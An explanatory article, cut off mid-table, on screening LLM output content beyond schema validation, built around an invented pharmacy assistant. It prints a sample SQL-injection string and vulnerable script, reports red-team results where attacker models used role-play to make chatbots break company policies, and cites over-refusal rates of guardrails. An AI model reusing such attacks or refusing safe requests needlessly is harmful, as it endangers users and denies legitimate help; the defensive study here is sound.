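# Content checks for free text and code written by language models: what schema validation cannot catch, and how to screen for it

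## What a schema check proves about an output, and what it cannot

Many companies now pass text generated by large language models to other software instead of showing it to a person. That software needs the text in a predictable format, usually JSON, a plain-text notation for records made of named fields and values. A schema usually defines the format. It is a machine-readable description of which fields a record must have, what type each value must be and which values a field may take. A *schema check* tests whether an output matches the schema.

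A schema check determines whether an output has the right form, but not whether a summary is true, whether advice could hurt the person who follows it, or whether code is safe to run. Those questions require a *content check*, which tests an output's content or behavior against a written policy, a source text or a security requirement.

### How validation and constrained decoding work

Most developers write their schemas in a language called JSON Schema, which can fix the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern that a string must match. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 9,500 real schemas, mostly from public software projects.

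Take an invented pharmacy chain whose assistant files customer questions as JSON records, summarises medicine leaflets and writes small database scripts for staff. A schema for its records might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["customer_id", "medicine", "urgency", "advice"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "customer_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C[0-9]{6}$"},
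    "medicine": {"type": "string"},
    "urgency": {"enum": ["routine", "same_day", "emergency"]},
    "advice": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 300}
  }
}
```

A validator first parses the text and rejects it if a bracket is missing. It then checks the output against each rule in the schema. The output must be an object with all four fields and no others. The customer number must be a C followed by six digits, the urgency must be one of the three permitted words, and the advice must be a string of at most 300 characters. If the output meets every rule, the record is valid.

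Validation checks an output after the model has finished, while constrained decoding restricts what the model can write as it goes. At each step, a model scores every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and picks the next token according to those scores. A separate piece of software, called a grammar engine, works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so the model cannot pick them. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark (to start a field name) or a closing brace (for an empty object) can follow an opening brace. If the engine is exact, every completed output fits the grammar by construction, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) puts it. An output that hits its length limit partway through is still broken JSON.

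Enforcing a schema during generation no longer has to slow the model down much. On one set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token for the model alone, 6.4 with an engine called Guidance, and 30.3 with another called Outlines. Guidance saves time by filling in tokens without running the model wherever the schema allows only one option.

Schema coverage is less complete. The best engine in the study handled twice as many real schemas as the worst, and the commercial providers supported only a conservative subset of the schema language. Amazon Bedrock rejects any schema that uses an unsupported feature, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output is therefore sensible even when the provider promises that it will match the schema.

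### Three bad outputs that pass

A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks the pharmacy's assistant about ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant files this record:

```json
{
  "customer_id": "C204518",
  "medicine": "ibuprofen",
  "urgency": "routine",
  "advice": "Ibuprofen is fine alongside your warfarin. Take two tablets, and two more if the pain comes back."
}
```

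Every rule in the schema holds. The advice is dangerous, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin.

The second output is a summary of a leaflet for 500 mg paracetamol tablets. The leaflet allows adults one or two tablets every four to six hours, and no more than eight in 24 hours. The summary reads: "Adults can take one or two tablets every four hours, up to twelve in 24 hours." This is fluent and internally consistent, since six doses of two tablets make twelve. But twelve tablets contain six grams of paracetamol, which exceeds the leaflet's limit of four grams, and too much paracetamol damages the liver. A schema that requires only a string of reasonable length accepts the summary.

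For the third output, a member of staff asks for a script that looks up a customer's prescriptions:

```python
import sqlite3, sys

db = sqlite3.connect("pharmacy.db")
name = sys.argv[1]
query = f"SELECT name, medicine FROM prescriptions WHERE name = '{name}'"
for row in db.execute(query):
    print(row)
```

Python parses this code without errors, and it works for a customer called Okafor, but it crashes for O'Brien because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early. More seriously, the same flaw allows SQL injection. Anyone who can choose the name can enter `x' OR '1'='1`, which makes the condition true for every row, and the script then prints every customer's prescriptions. The fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name to the database separately.

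### Why a better validator would not close the gap

A validator can always determine whether a record satisfies a schema, provided the schema's internal references don't form a loop. The record and the schema are both finite, and each rule requires only a small comparison, so the validator can check every rule and return a correct yes or no for any record.

Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour of programs. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always report correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

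The argument rests on the halting problem, the task of determining for every program whether it ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program P that never touches the pharmacy's prescriptions table, we can write a script that runs P and then deletes the table. This script deletes the table if and only if P finishes. A checker that could always determine whether a script deletes the table could therefore determine whether P finishes, which no procedure can do for every P.

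The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes, never returns "unknown" and is right about how every program behaves. Schema validation offers that combination when it checks whether an input fits a schema. A checker can still prove that a particular script is safe. It can also refuse every script it cannot prove harmless, which lets no harmful script through but rejects some good ones. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. For example, it is often visible in the code that a script pastes a variable into a query string, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, can look for this. Programs in languages without open-ended loops can also fall outside the theorem. Real computers fall outside it in principle because their memory is finite, but they have far too many possible states to check them all.

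Whether a piece of prose is correct can depend on information outside the text. "Take two 500 mg tablets every six hours" is ordinary paracetamol advice for a healthy adult but an overdose for a small child. A check that reads only that sentence must give the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Supplying the leaflet and the patient's age helps a great deal, but the check then has to interpret the leaflet, and a phrase such as "unless your doctor has told you otherwise" refers to a fact that neither the advice nor the leaflet contains.

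### Wrong values in valid records

The problems described so far occur in free text and code, but they also occur in the short fields that a schema constrains most tightly.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, used restaurant orders to measure how often schema-valid outputs are correct. Li wrote 300 customer requests against a seven-item menu, each with a hand-coded correct answer. Some were simple, while others involved negations, unavailable items or a conflict with an allergy or diet the customer had mentioned. Four open models handled all 300 requests twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. Under enforcement, every output was schema-valid, but the strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got only 81.3% of the requests entirely right, and the other three got 36.0%, 30.7% and 2.0%.

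Entire correctness is a harsh standard, since a missing default size counts as a failure. Li therefore separately counted orders that a model marked as accepted but that nobody should carry out. With the schema enforced, the strongest model produced none of these, and the others produced them in 8.3%, 14.3% and 41.7% of cases. In one case, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and the smallest model accepted the order in valid JSON. Enforcing the schema reduced unsafe acceptances for two of the models, by 5.0 and 3.3 percentage points, and made no significant difference for the other two. The menu is tiny and the models are modest, so a pharmacy could not use these figures to estimate its own error rate. They do show that a model's output can match the schema every time and still have almost any rate of errors in its content.

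*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including commercial ones, on a task closer to the pharmacy's: filling in a record from a source text. On 5,000 text passages, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.9% of the time but got only 82.5% of the individual values right. GLM-4.7 had the highest value accuracy, at 83.0%. Even the best models got every field right in only about half of the records. On meeting transcripts, which are much longer, the best value accuracy was 23.7%. In one meeting, people discussed customers aged 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35", an error no schema check would catch.

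These figures overstate the errors somewhat. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" fails where the answer key has "American", and correct list items fail if they are in a different order. One example schema includes a free-text field for reasoning, which two good answers would seldom word identically. The best models score about 88% on text under a softer measure that gives credit for overlapping words. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and their company has a model in the ranking.

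In a small side experiment with three models on the 115 meeting transcripts, having the provider enforce the schema changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement also did not guarantee valid output, and GPT-5.4's rate of valid output fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The paper does not explain the drop, but the cap on output length is one possible cause.

### What a tighter schema buys, and where it stops

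Schema checks are still worth running. They take very little computation, they give the same result every time, and a record that fails one needs no further examination. A careful schema also catches some errors in content. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) reports extracted layer widths that were ten times too small (0.38 instead of 3.8), probably because the model confused two units of length. The researchers put numeric ranges in their schema and sent any value outside them back to the model. A pharmacy could use ranges in the same way to catch confusion between milligrams and grams. But a range check catches only implausible values, so it may miss an error such as twelve tablets a day.

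The larger gain comes from removing free text where nobody needs it. *Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to express how much freedom a constraint leaves. At each step *t*, count the tokens that the engine admits, |M<sub>t</sub>|, take the logarithm to base 2, and add up the results over the whole output:

free bits = Σ<sub>t</sub> log₂ |M<sub>t</sub>|

A fixed string scores zero bits because it leaves the model no choice. In a free-text field, the engine allows nearly the whole vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens each step adds almost 17 bits, and a 40-token piece of advice comes to about 660. Replacing the "advice" field with a choice of four codes (ask the pharmacist, read section 3 of the leaflet, call an ambulance, no advice needed) reduces that to roughly 2 bits. A pharmacist writes the text for each code once, so the sentence about warfarin can no longer occur. The assistant can still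 choose the wrong code. Li's models picked "accepted" for the peanut allergy even with only three permitted values for the status of an order. But checking one choice among four is much easier than checking any sentence in English.

Constraining the output this way works only partly for leaflet summaries. The pharmacy can copy the maximum dose from its product database into a fixed slot, and probably should. But the rest of the leaflet is full of exceptions for body weight, liver disease, pregnancy and other medicines. If the grammar lets the model explain an exception in ordinary sentences, it also allows the sentence about twelve tablets. To exclude every false sentence about the leaflet, the grammar would have to contain the correct facts already, so writing it would in effect mean writing the summary.

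The same limit applies to code. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to hold a model to the grammar of a full programming language at close to normal speed. But the prescription script already follows Python's grammar, so this would not prevent the injection. The pharmacy could go further and let the assistant choose only from a catalogue of approved queries with slots for the names. That is probably the better design for requests that come up every week, but it fails for requests that nobody foresaw, which are the reason for having an assistant that writes scripts.

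Constraints can also block tool calls. Many assistants call external tools by writing a special tag into their output. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that the model cannot produce these tags while a JSON grammar is active. An assistant under that constraint could not look up the leaflet halfway through its answer.

The evidence on how format constraints affect answer quality is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. One found that naive constraints push a model towards valid but worse answers, and the other found that format restrictions weaken its reasoning. But in their own tests, Geng and colleagues found that constraints improved performance on the underlying tasks by up to 4%. The effect probably depends on the engine and the task, so a team would benefit from measuring it on its own product.

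### Where security standards draw the line

The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. One entry, MITRE's *CWE-1426*, dates from 2024 and covers any product that calls a generative model without adequately checking that the outputs fit the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". A product that only validates outputs against a schema can still have this weakness, because an output can match the schema and violate the policy. The entry's remedies include running the model's output without special privileges and moderating it with a separate component outside the system. One such component is a guard model, which labels another model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not.

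MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under the entry, partly because the entry may still change and partly because a vulnerability often has a more specific underlying cause. For example, MITRE recommends the label "code injection" when an application passes model output directly to something that executes it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is more detailed. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements at three levels of strictness, and its seventh chapter covers model behaviour and output control. A pre-1.0 draft of that chapter, available in a partly Japanese translation as *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, put format enforcement, hallucination detection (finding statements the model has made up) and safety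 filtering in separate sections. The draft's basic level required all three: a strict schema check on every output, an estimate of how reliable each answer is, and an automatic classifier that scans every response.

That classifier covered hate, harassment and sexual violence. The warfarin advice fits none of those categories, so a pharmacy could run the classifier faithfully and still send the advice out. The draft's strictest level came closer to addressing this problem. It called for an independent second check, such as a comparison with trusted sources, on any answer that the operator's own policy classes as high-risk.

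OWASP also publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers failing to validate and clean up a model's output before passing it to other systems, and lists SQL injection among its examples. It expressly excludes people's overreliance on the accuracy of what a model tells them. The prescription script fits this entry, while the false leaflet summary belongs under misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation in the 2026 edition covers credible but incorrect or unsupported output that could influence a decision.

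In the 2026 edition, which appeared in August, improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the steepest fall on the list. A place on the list is relative to nine other risks, so the fall does not show that the problem has shrunk. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it was "a relative move on a crowded list". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the entry's scope grew.

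Three quarters of the score came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a set of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incident counts can also mislead. Prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, would have dropped off the list if only incidents had counted. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against it, so that fewer clean cases reach the databases. The same may be true of output handling, where the standard defences are decades old.

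Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Practitioners had voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. According to Invicti, this was the widest gap between votes and incidents on the list. For a team deciding whether to check its summaries, that gap matters more than output handling's drop in the ranking.

### Counting a check's errors

Unlike a schema check, which always determines correctly whether an output fits the schema, a content check will make errors, for the reasons above. A team therefore needs a way to count them. Suppose the pharmacy's staff read 1,000 of the assistant's outputs, find 50 unacceptable, and compare their judgments with a content check's results.

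| | Check flags it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable output | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable output | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The 20 acceptable outputs that the check flagged are *false positives*. The 10 unacceptable ones that it let through are *misses*, or false negatives. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad, here 40 of 60, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of bad outputs that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *F1* combines the two:

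F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This check has an F1 of 73%. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, while an ordinary average can hide the imbalance. For example, a check that flags all 1,000 outputs has 100% recall and 5% precision, which average to 52.5%, but its F1 is under 10%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when bad outputs are rare. The content check in the table scores 97%. If all 1,000 outputs have the right form, a schema check would flag none of them and still score 95%, with a recall of zero. F1 can also mislead, because it weighs precision and recall equally. If a missed overdose is far worse for the pharmacy than a needless review by a pharmacist, recall matters more, and precision and recall should be reported side by side.

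## Writing the rules the content checks will apply

The pharmacy can count a check's errors only if its staff agree on which outputs are unacceptable. A *content policy* settles this by listing the outputs that may not reach the user, with definitions and examples. Many teams start with a vague rule such as "no medical advice". Under that rule, one pharmacist could reasonably block "Take these tablets with food", while another could reasonably allow it because the same words appear on the box.

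Vague wording makes models disagree too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, then asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

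### From a wish to a rule

The rule "No medical advice" combines two kinds of prohibition. A *banned topic* is a subject the product must not discuss, even if the particular sentence is harmless. An *unsafe recommendation* is advice on a permitted subject that could hurt someone who followed it. A judge (the person or program applying the rule) can enforce a banned topic just by recognising the subject, but also needs medical facts to spot an unsafe recommendation. Banning painkillers as a topic would prevent the warfarin error, but the pharmacy's assistant could then no longer answer some of the most common questions customers ask.

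A rule must also distinguish mentioning something from instructing someone to do it. "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" shares most of its words with the dangerous advice to take them together. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on replies that quote hateful or false statements in order to rebut them. GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate, but it mistook the quotation for the writer's own view in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors. The models are old, but a sentence explaining the distinction is easy to add.

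The rule should state what the judge may see. A judge can't assess an answer such as "Yes, that's fine" without the customer's question, but an alarming question can bias the judge against a harmless answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) includes unsafe prompts with safe responses among the cases that most divided its model annotators. To reduce this risk, the rule can state that the verdict applies to the output and that the question should be used only to interpret it.

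Some rules depend on facts that no judge will have. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) discarded rules such as one allowing medical advice if a physician has authorised it, because the conversation doesn't show whether that happened. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. A pharmacy still needs its output to be accurate, so it can give the judge the leaflet and ask whether the output matches it.

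Each rule needs a severity and an action. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that takes a policy as input at run time, includes a sample spam policy. Its tiers range from harmless messages to fraud, and cases in the highest tier are escalated. The guide recommends stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person. It also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and including four to six short borderline examples, with some on each side of the line.

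### Four rules for the pharmacy's assistant

The pharmacy's first draft might contain these four rules. If an output breaks more than one, staff take the action for the most severe.

*Rule 1: treating animals (banned topic).* The output breaks this rule if it discusses medicines or treatment for an animal. Telling the reader to contact a vet does not break it.

- Judge sees: the question and the output.
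- Severity and action: low; replace the output with "Please ask your vet about medicines for animals."
- Breaks the rule: "Vets sometimes give cetirizine to dogs with itchy skin." The sentence is true and harmless, but it discusses treating an animal.
- Does not break it: "Keep these tablets away from children and pets." This mentions pets, but it is about storage.

*Rule 2: dangerous use of a medicine (unsafe recommendation).* An output breaks this rule if it recommends a use that the medicine's leaflet warns against, or if it answers a question about such a use by calling it safe, common or harmless. "Use" covers the dose, the person's age and health, and any other medicines they take.

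- Judge sees: the question, the output and the leaflet for every medicine that either one names.
- Severity and action: high; withhold the output and pass the question to a pharmacist.
- Breaks the rule: "Many people take ibuprofen alongside warfarin." This gives no instruction, but a customer who asked whether they could combine the two would take it as a yes.
- Does not break it: "Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin, so don't take it." This names the combination only to warn against it.

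*Rule 3: doses in leaflet summaries.* A summary breaks this rule if it gives a dose, interval, age limit or maximum that differs from the leaflet's, or if it gives a dose without the leaflet's maximum.

- Judge sees: the summary and the leaflet.
- Severity and action: high; show the customer the leaflet instead.
- Breaks the rule: "Adults can take one or two tablets every four to six hours." This matches the paracetamol leaflet, but without the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours, a reader could take twelve.
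- Does not break it: "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, up to 4 g in 24 hours." Eight tablets contain 4 g, so the limit is the same in another unit.

*Rule 4: values in database queries (code).* The script inserts a value from outside itself into the text of a query instead of using a placeholder. Such values include arguments, typed input, and the contents of files and databases.

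- Judge sees: the script alone.
- Severity and action: high; withhold the script and have the assistant rewrite it.
- Breaks the rule: a script that deletes apostrophes from a customer's name and then inserts the name into the query. This may stop the attack described earlier, but the rule covers the method, so that reviewers don't have to assess every home-made filter. The script also can't find O'Brien.
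- Does not break it: a script that counts the rows in two tables by inserting each table's name into a query, where both names appear in the script itself. No outside value reaches the query.

All four describe something a reader can find in the output. Varshney and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the model that drafted their policies and told it to leave out subjective words such as "appropriate".

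### Testing the rules on two people

The pharmacy can test these rules before anyone builds software. Two members of staff label the same outputs without conferring, and the team compares their verdicts. Suppose they apply Rule 2 to 100 outputs, including many borderline ones:

| | B: breaks the rule | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks the rule | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| A: acceptable | 4 | 70 | 74 |
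| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 84 outputs, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both consider most outputs acceptable. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance if two people each flagged outputs at their own rate, independently of each other. Both would flag an output with probability 0.26 × 0.18, and both would accept it with probability 0.74 × 0.82, so p<sub>e</sub> is about 0.65. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

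The number shows that there is a problem, but the team has to read the disagreements to find it. Suppose that ten of the 12 outputs that only A flagged resemble this one: "You can take ibuprofen if you have mild asthma." The leaflet tells people with asthma to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. A counted that as a warning against the use, and B did not. The phrase "warns against" had seemed clear to whoever wrote it. The team replaces it:

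> The output recommends a use that the medicine's leaflet labels "do not take" or "ask a doctor or pharmacist first", or answers a question about such a use by calling it safe, common or harmless. Telling the reader to ask first does not break the rule.

The asthma output now breaks the rule, and the team adds it to the examples. The two then label 100 new outputs, because they would remember discussing the old ones. Suppose both flag 24, each flags two that the other accepts, and both accept 72. Agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.90.

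Kappa depends heavily on the mix of outputs. If each person flagged three outputs in 100, with one in common, they would agree on 96% of the outputs, but kappa would be 0.31. A random sample of the assistant's work would probably contain few violations, so a team that wants a stable figure should seek out difficult cases. There is no universal pass mark. Chakrabarti and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.9 between human raters, treating one person's labels as the answer key for the other's.

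People may still disagree about some cases after the rules are rewritten. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 in a random sample. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which also improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. With the refined guidelines, the pair still disagreed on 120 posts in one harder set and 163 in another, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that a written policy sometimes permits more than one decision, so people can disagree without either being wrong. For Rule 2, the pharmacy could send such cases to a pharmacist.

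Rewriting a rule to make it clearer can also change its meaning. He and colleagues had a small model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement, measured as entropy, which is 0 when every reading gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The rewritten version required them not to "promote or condone" it, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But a cake recipe plainly satisfies the new version and arguably breaks the old one, since it does not oppose cruelty. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. The pharmacy's rewrite of Rule 2 is probably stricter than some staff intended, so a pharmacist should approve it.

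Models can reduce the work of finding ambiguous wording in a policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a model reword a policy without changing its meaning, then used an automated labeller to apply both versions to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed and revised the policy. The process was repeated until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

Asking a model directly whether a rule is ambiguous works much less well. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by asking raters whether the policy permits each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the raters' average answer for a case, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion splits evenly. The policy's score is the average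 over all cases. For 20 policies on campus speech, scores from simulated raters had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people, while a model's direct ratings of ambiguity correlated only weakly with the real people's scores. When the researchers designed policies to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, so simulated raters can suggest which rules to examine but can't replace the two members of staff.

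### Splitting a rule into yes-or-no questions

Rule 2 asks a judge to settle several things at once: what the leaflet restricts, what the customer asked, and whether the output recommends the use or calls it safe. An alternative is to ask about each fact separately and let explicit logic combine the answers. Each yes-or-no statement is a *predicate*. In ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, Rule 2 might become:

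```
breaks_rule_2 :- leaflet_restricts_use, output_recommends_use.
breaks_rule_2 :- leaflet_restricts_use, question_about_use, output_calls_use_safe.
```

A comma means "and", and separate lines are alternatives. The pharmacy could answer the question about the leaflet from its product database instead of using a model. It could also compute kappa for each predicate to see which part of the rule its staff read differently.

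Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built a guardrail on this principle. Its smallest version has four predicates and two main rules, shown here with shorter names:

```
unsafe_help :- harmful_request, harmful_instructions.
over_refusal :- harmless_context, refusal.
```

A model drafts a response, and a judge model then judges whether each predicate is true. The system takes the judge's probabilities for the tokens "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. ProbLog treats the predicates as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities within a rule. If a rule for unsafe help scores above 0.5, the system tells the model to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule for over-refusal scores above 0.5, it tells the model to answer helpfully. If no rule of either kind scores above 0.5, it recommends keeping the draft.

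In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the model refused. The judge gave "refusal" a probability of 0.867 and "harmless context" 0.621. Their product is about 0.54, so the system called for a helpful answer. But multiplying can keep a rule from triggering even when each condition is likely. If the judge gives each of two conditions a probability of 0.7, the product is only 0.49 and the rule doesn't trigger.

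The researchers tested the system on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. All four methods used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, and a different model graded the final responses:

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts given harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
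| Model judges the response against the policy | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard, 16 predicates | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on one unsafe prompt, compared with 12 for the ordinary judge, but it refused or limited nearly three times as many safe prompts. With four predicates, the rates were 16.4% and 2.0%. Going from 16 predicates to 24 changed neither rate. The differences are only a few prompts, and the rules include predicates for figurative and historical language, which suit this benchmark well. A pharmacy would have to write its own predicates and might not do as well.

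The explicit logic is most useful when something goes wrong. One prompt asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the final response explained the procedure. The benchmark counts this prompt as unsafe, although the label is debatable. The judge gave "harmful request" a probability of only 0.060. ProbLog combined the numbers correctly, but no predicate covered other people's records or whether the user had permission. Chatterji and colleagues could therefore name the predicates to add, which they could not have done from an ordinary judge's one-word verdict.

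### Whether instructing the model is enough

In the PL-Guard experiment, putting a clear policy in the assistant's instructions stopped all the harmful help, but the model also refused or limited a third of the safe requests.

Varshney and colleagues studied policies closer to the pharmacy's. Their Pluralistic Behavior Suite contains 300 invented company policies from 30 industries, with 1,100 prohibitions that a judge can check from the conversation alone. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models. The models fully carried out 9.6% to 19.0% of single requests for prohibited behaviour without the policy, and 0.2% to 3.9% with the policy in their instructions.

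Longer conversations made little difference when nobody was trying to break the rules. When a few permitted questions led up to a prohibited one, five of the models failed in at most 1.7% of cases, and the smallest Llama model in 7.9%. The researchers then had one model plan an attack and another carry it out, adapting to each reply. They tried up to five strategies for each prohibition, with at most seven turns per strategy, and counted the target model as failing if any strategy succeeded. GPT-4o failed on 25.1% of the prohibitions and the smaller Qwen3 model on 84.4%. Role-play was among the most effective strategies. Alternative medicine was one of the three industries in which GPT-4o did worst.

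The attack figures are probably somewhat too high. Two people who checked 26 of GPT-4o's responses agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73, but the model that judged the main results agreed with them at only 0.51. Some of the responses it marked as violations had little to do with the rule, or contained only generic or fictional information. The models tested are also well behind current ones, and few pharmacy customers will plan a seven-turn attack. Still, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean 20 violations in every 10,000 requests for something prohibited, and the pharmacy would not know which responses they were.

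A general-purpose safety filter would not find violations of a company's rules. When the models answered without a policy, such a filter flagged at most 0.4% of their responses as unsafe, although up to 19.0% fully broke the rules.

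## Detecting banned topics and harmful content in prose

Once the pharmacy has written its rules, it needs software to apply them to every answer. Developers mostly use four methods: word lists, similarity between embeddings, classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms, and models that read the deployer's own policy at run time. These are listed roughly in order of computing time, from microseconds per answer to several seconds or more.

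Two answers from the pharmacy's assistant show how the methods differ. Both concern Rule 1, which bans discussion of treating animals but allows referrals to a vet.

- The *Labrador answer* breaks the rule: "Cetirizine often helps a Labrador with itchy skin."
- The *storage answer* does not: "Keep these tablets away from children, pets and other animals. If you need medicine for a dog or cat, ask your vet."

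### Word lists and patterns

The simplest check searches each answer for forbidden words. Developers usually write the list as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. One for Rule 1 might be:

```
\b(animal|cat|dog|pet|vet)s?\b
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives, `s?` allows a plural, and `\b` marks the edge of a word, so that a search for "cat" doesn't match "medication". The software converts the answer to lower case, runs the pattern and flags any match.

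This pattern gets both answers wrong, with five matches in the storage answer and none in the Labrador answer. Adding "labrador" to the list fixes that one case, but the next answer may mention a spaniel or "your four-legged friend". Additions also bring new false positives. Adding "boxer" to catch the dog breed, for example, would also flag an answer in which a pharmacist might recommend loose boxer shorts to someone with a fungal infection.

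Patterns work well when the string itself is the problem. If the pharmacy forbids customer numbers in answers, a pattern for a C followed by six digits will catch every number in the standard format, and staff can see what it matched. The same goes for the name of a withdrawn product.

A word list can also select which outputs get a more expensive check. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) matched 2,195 rules to recorded runs of web-browsing agents. They used trigger words such as "confirm" and "delete", together with embedding similarity, to find rules that might be relevant, then refined the matches with further rules and a language model's scores. If the pharmacy did the same, a better judge could clear the storage answer. But the Labrador answer would never reach that judge, so a word list used as a first filter still limits recall.

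### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>²)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

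To use this for Rule 1, the pharmacy collects sentences that break the rule and stores their embeddings. The software splits each new answer into sentences, because one bad sentence may barely change the embedding of a long answer. It compares each sentence's embedding with every stored one and flags the answer if any cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the only stored example is "Vets sometimes give cetirizine to dogs with itchy skin", and that embeddings have just two numbers. The stored example has the embedding (3, 4), and the other values are equally invented:

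| Sentence | Breaks Rule 1? | Embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetirizine often helps a Labrador with itchy skin. | Yes | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| If you need medicine for a dog or cat, ask your vet. | No | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| A tortoise with a runny nose may need antibiotics. | Yes | (24, 7) | 0.80 |

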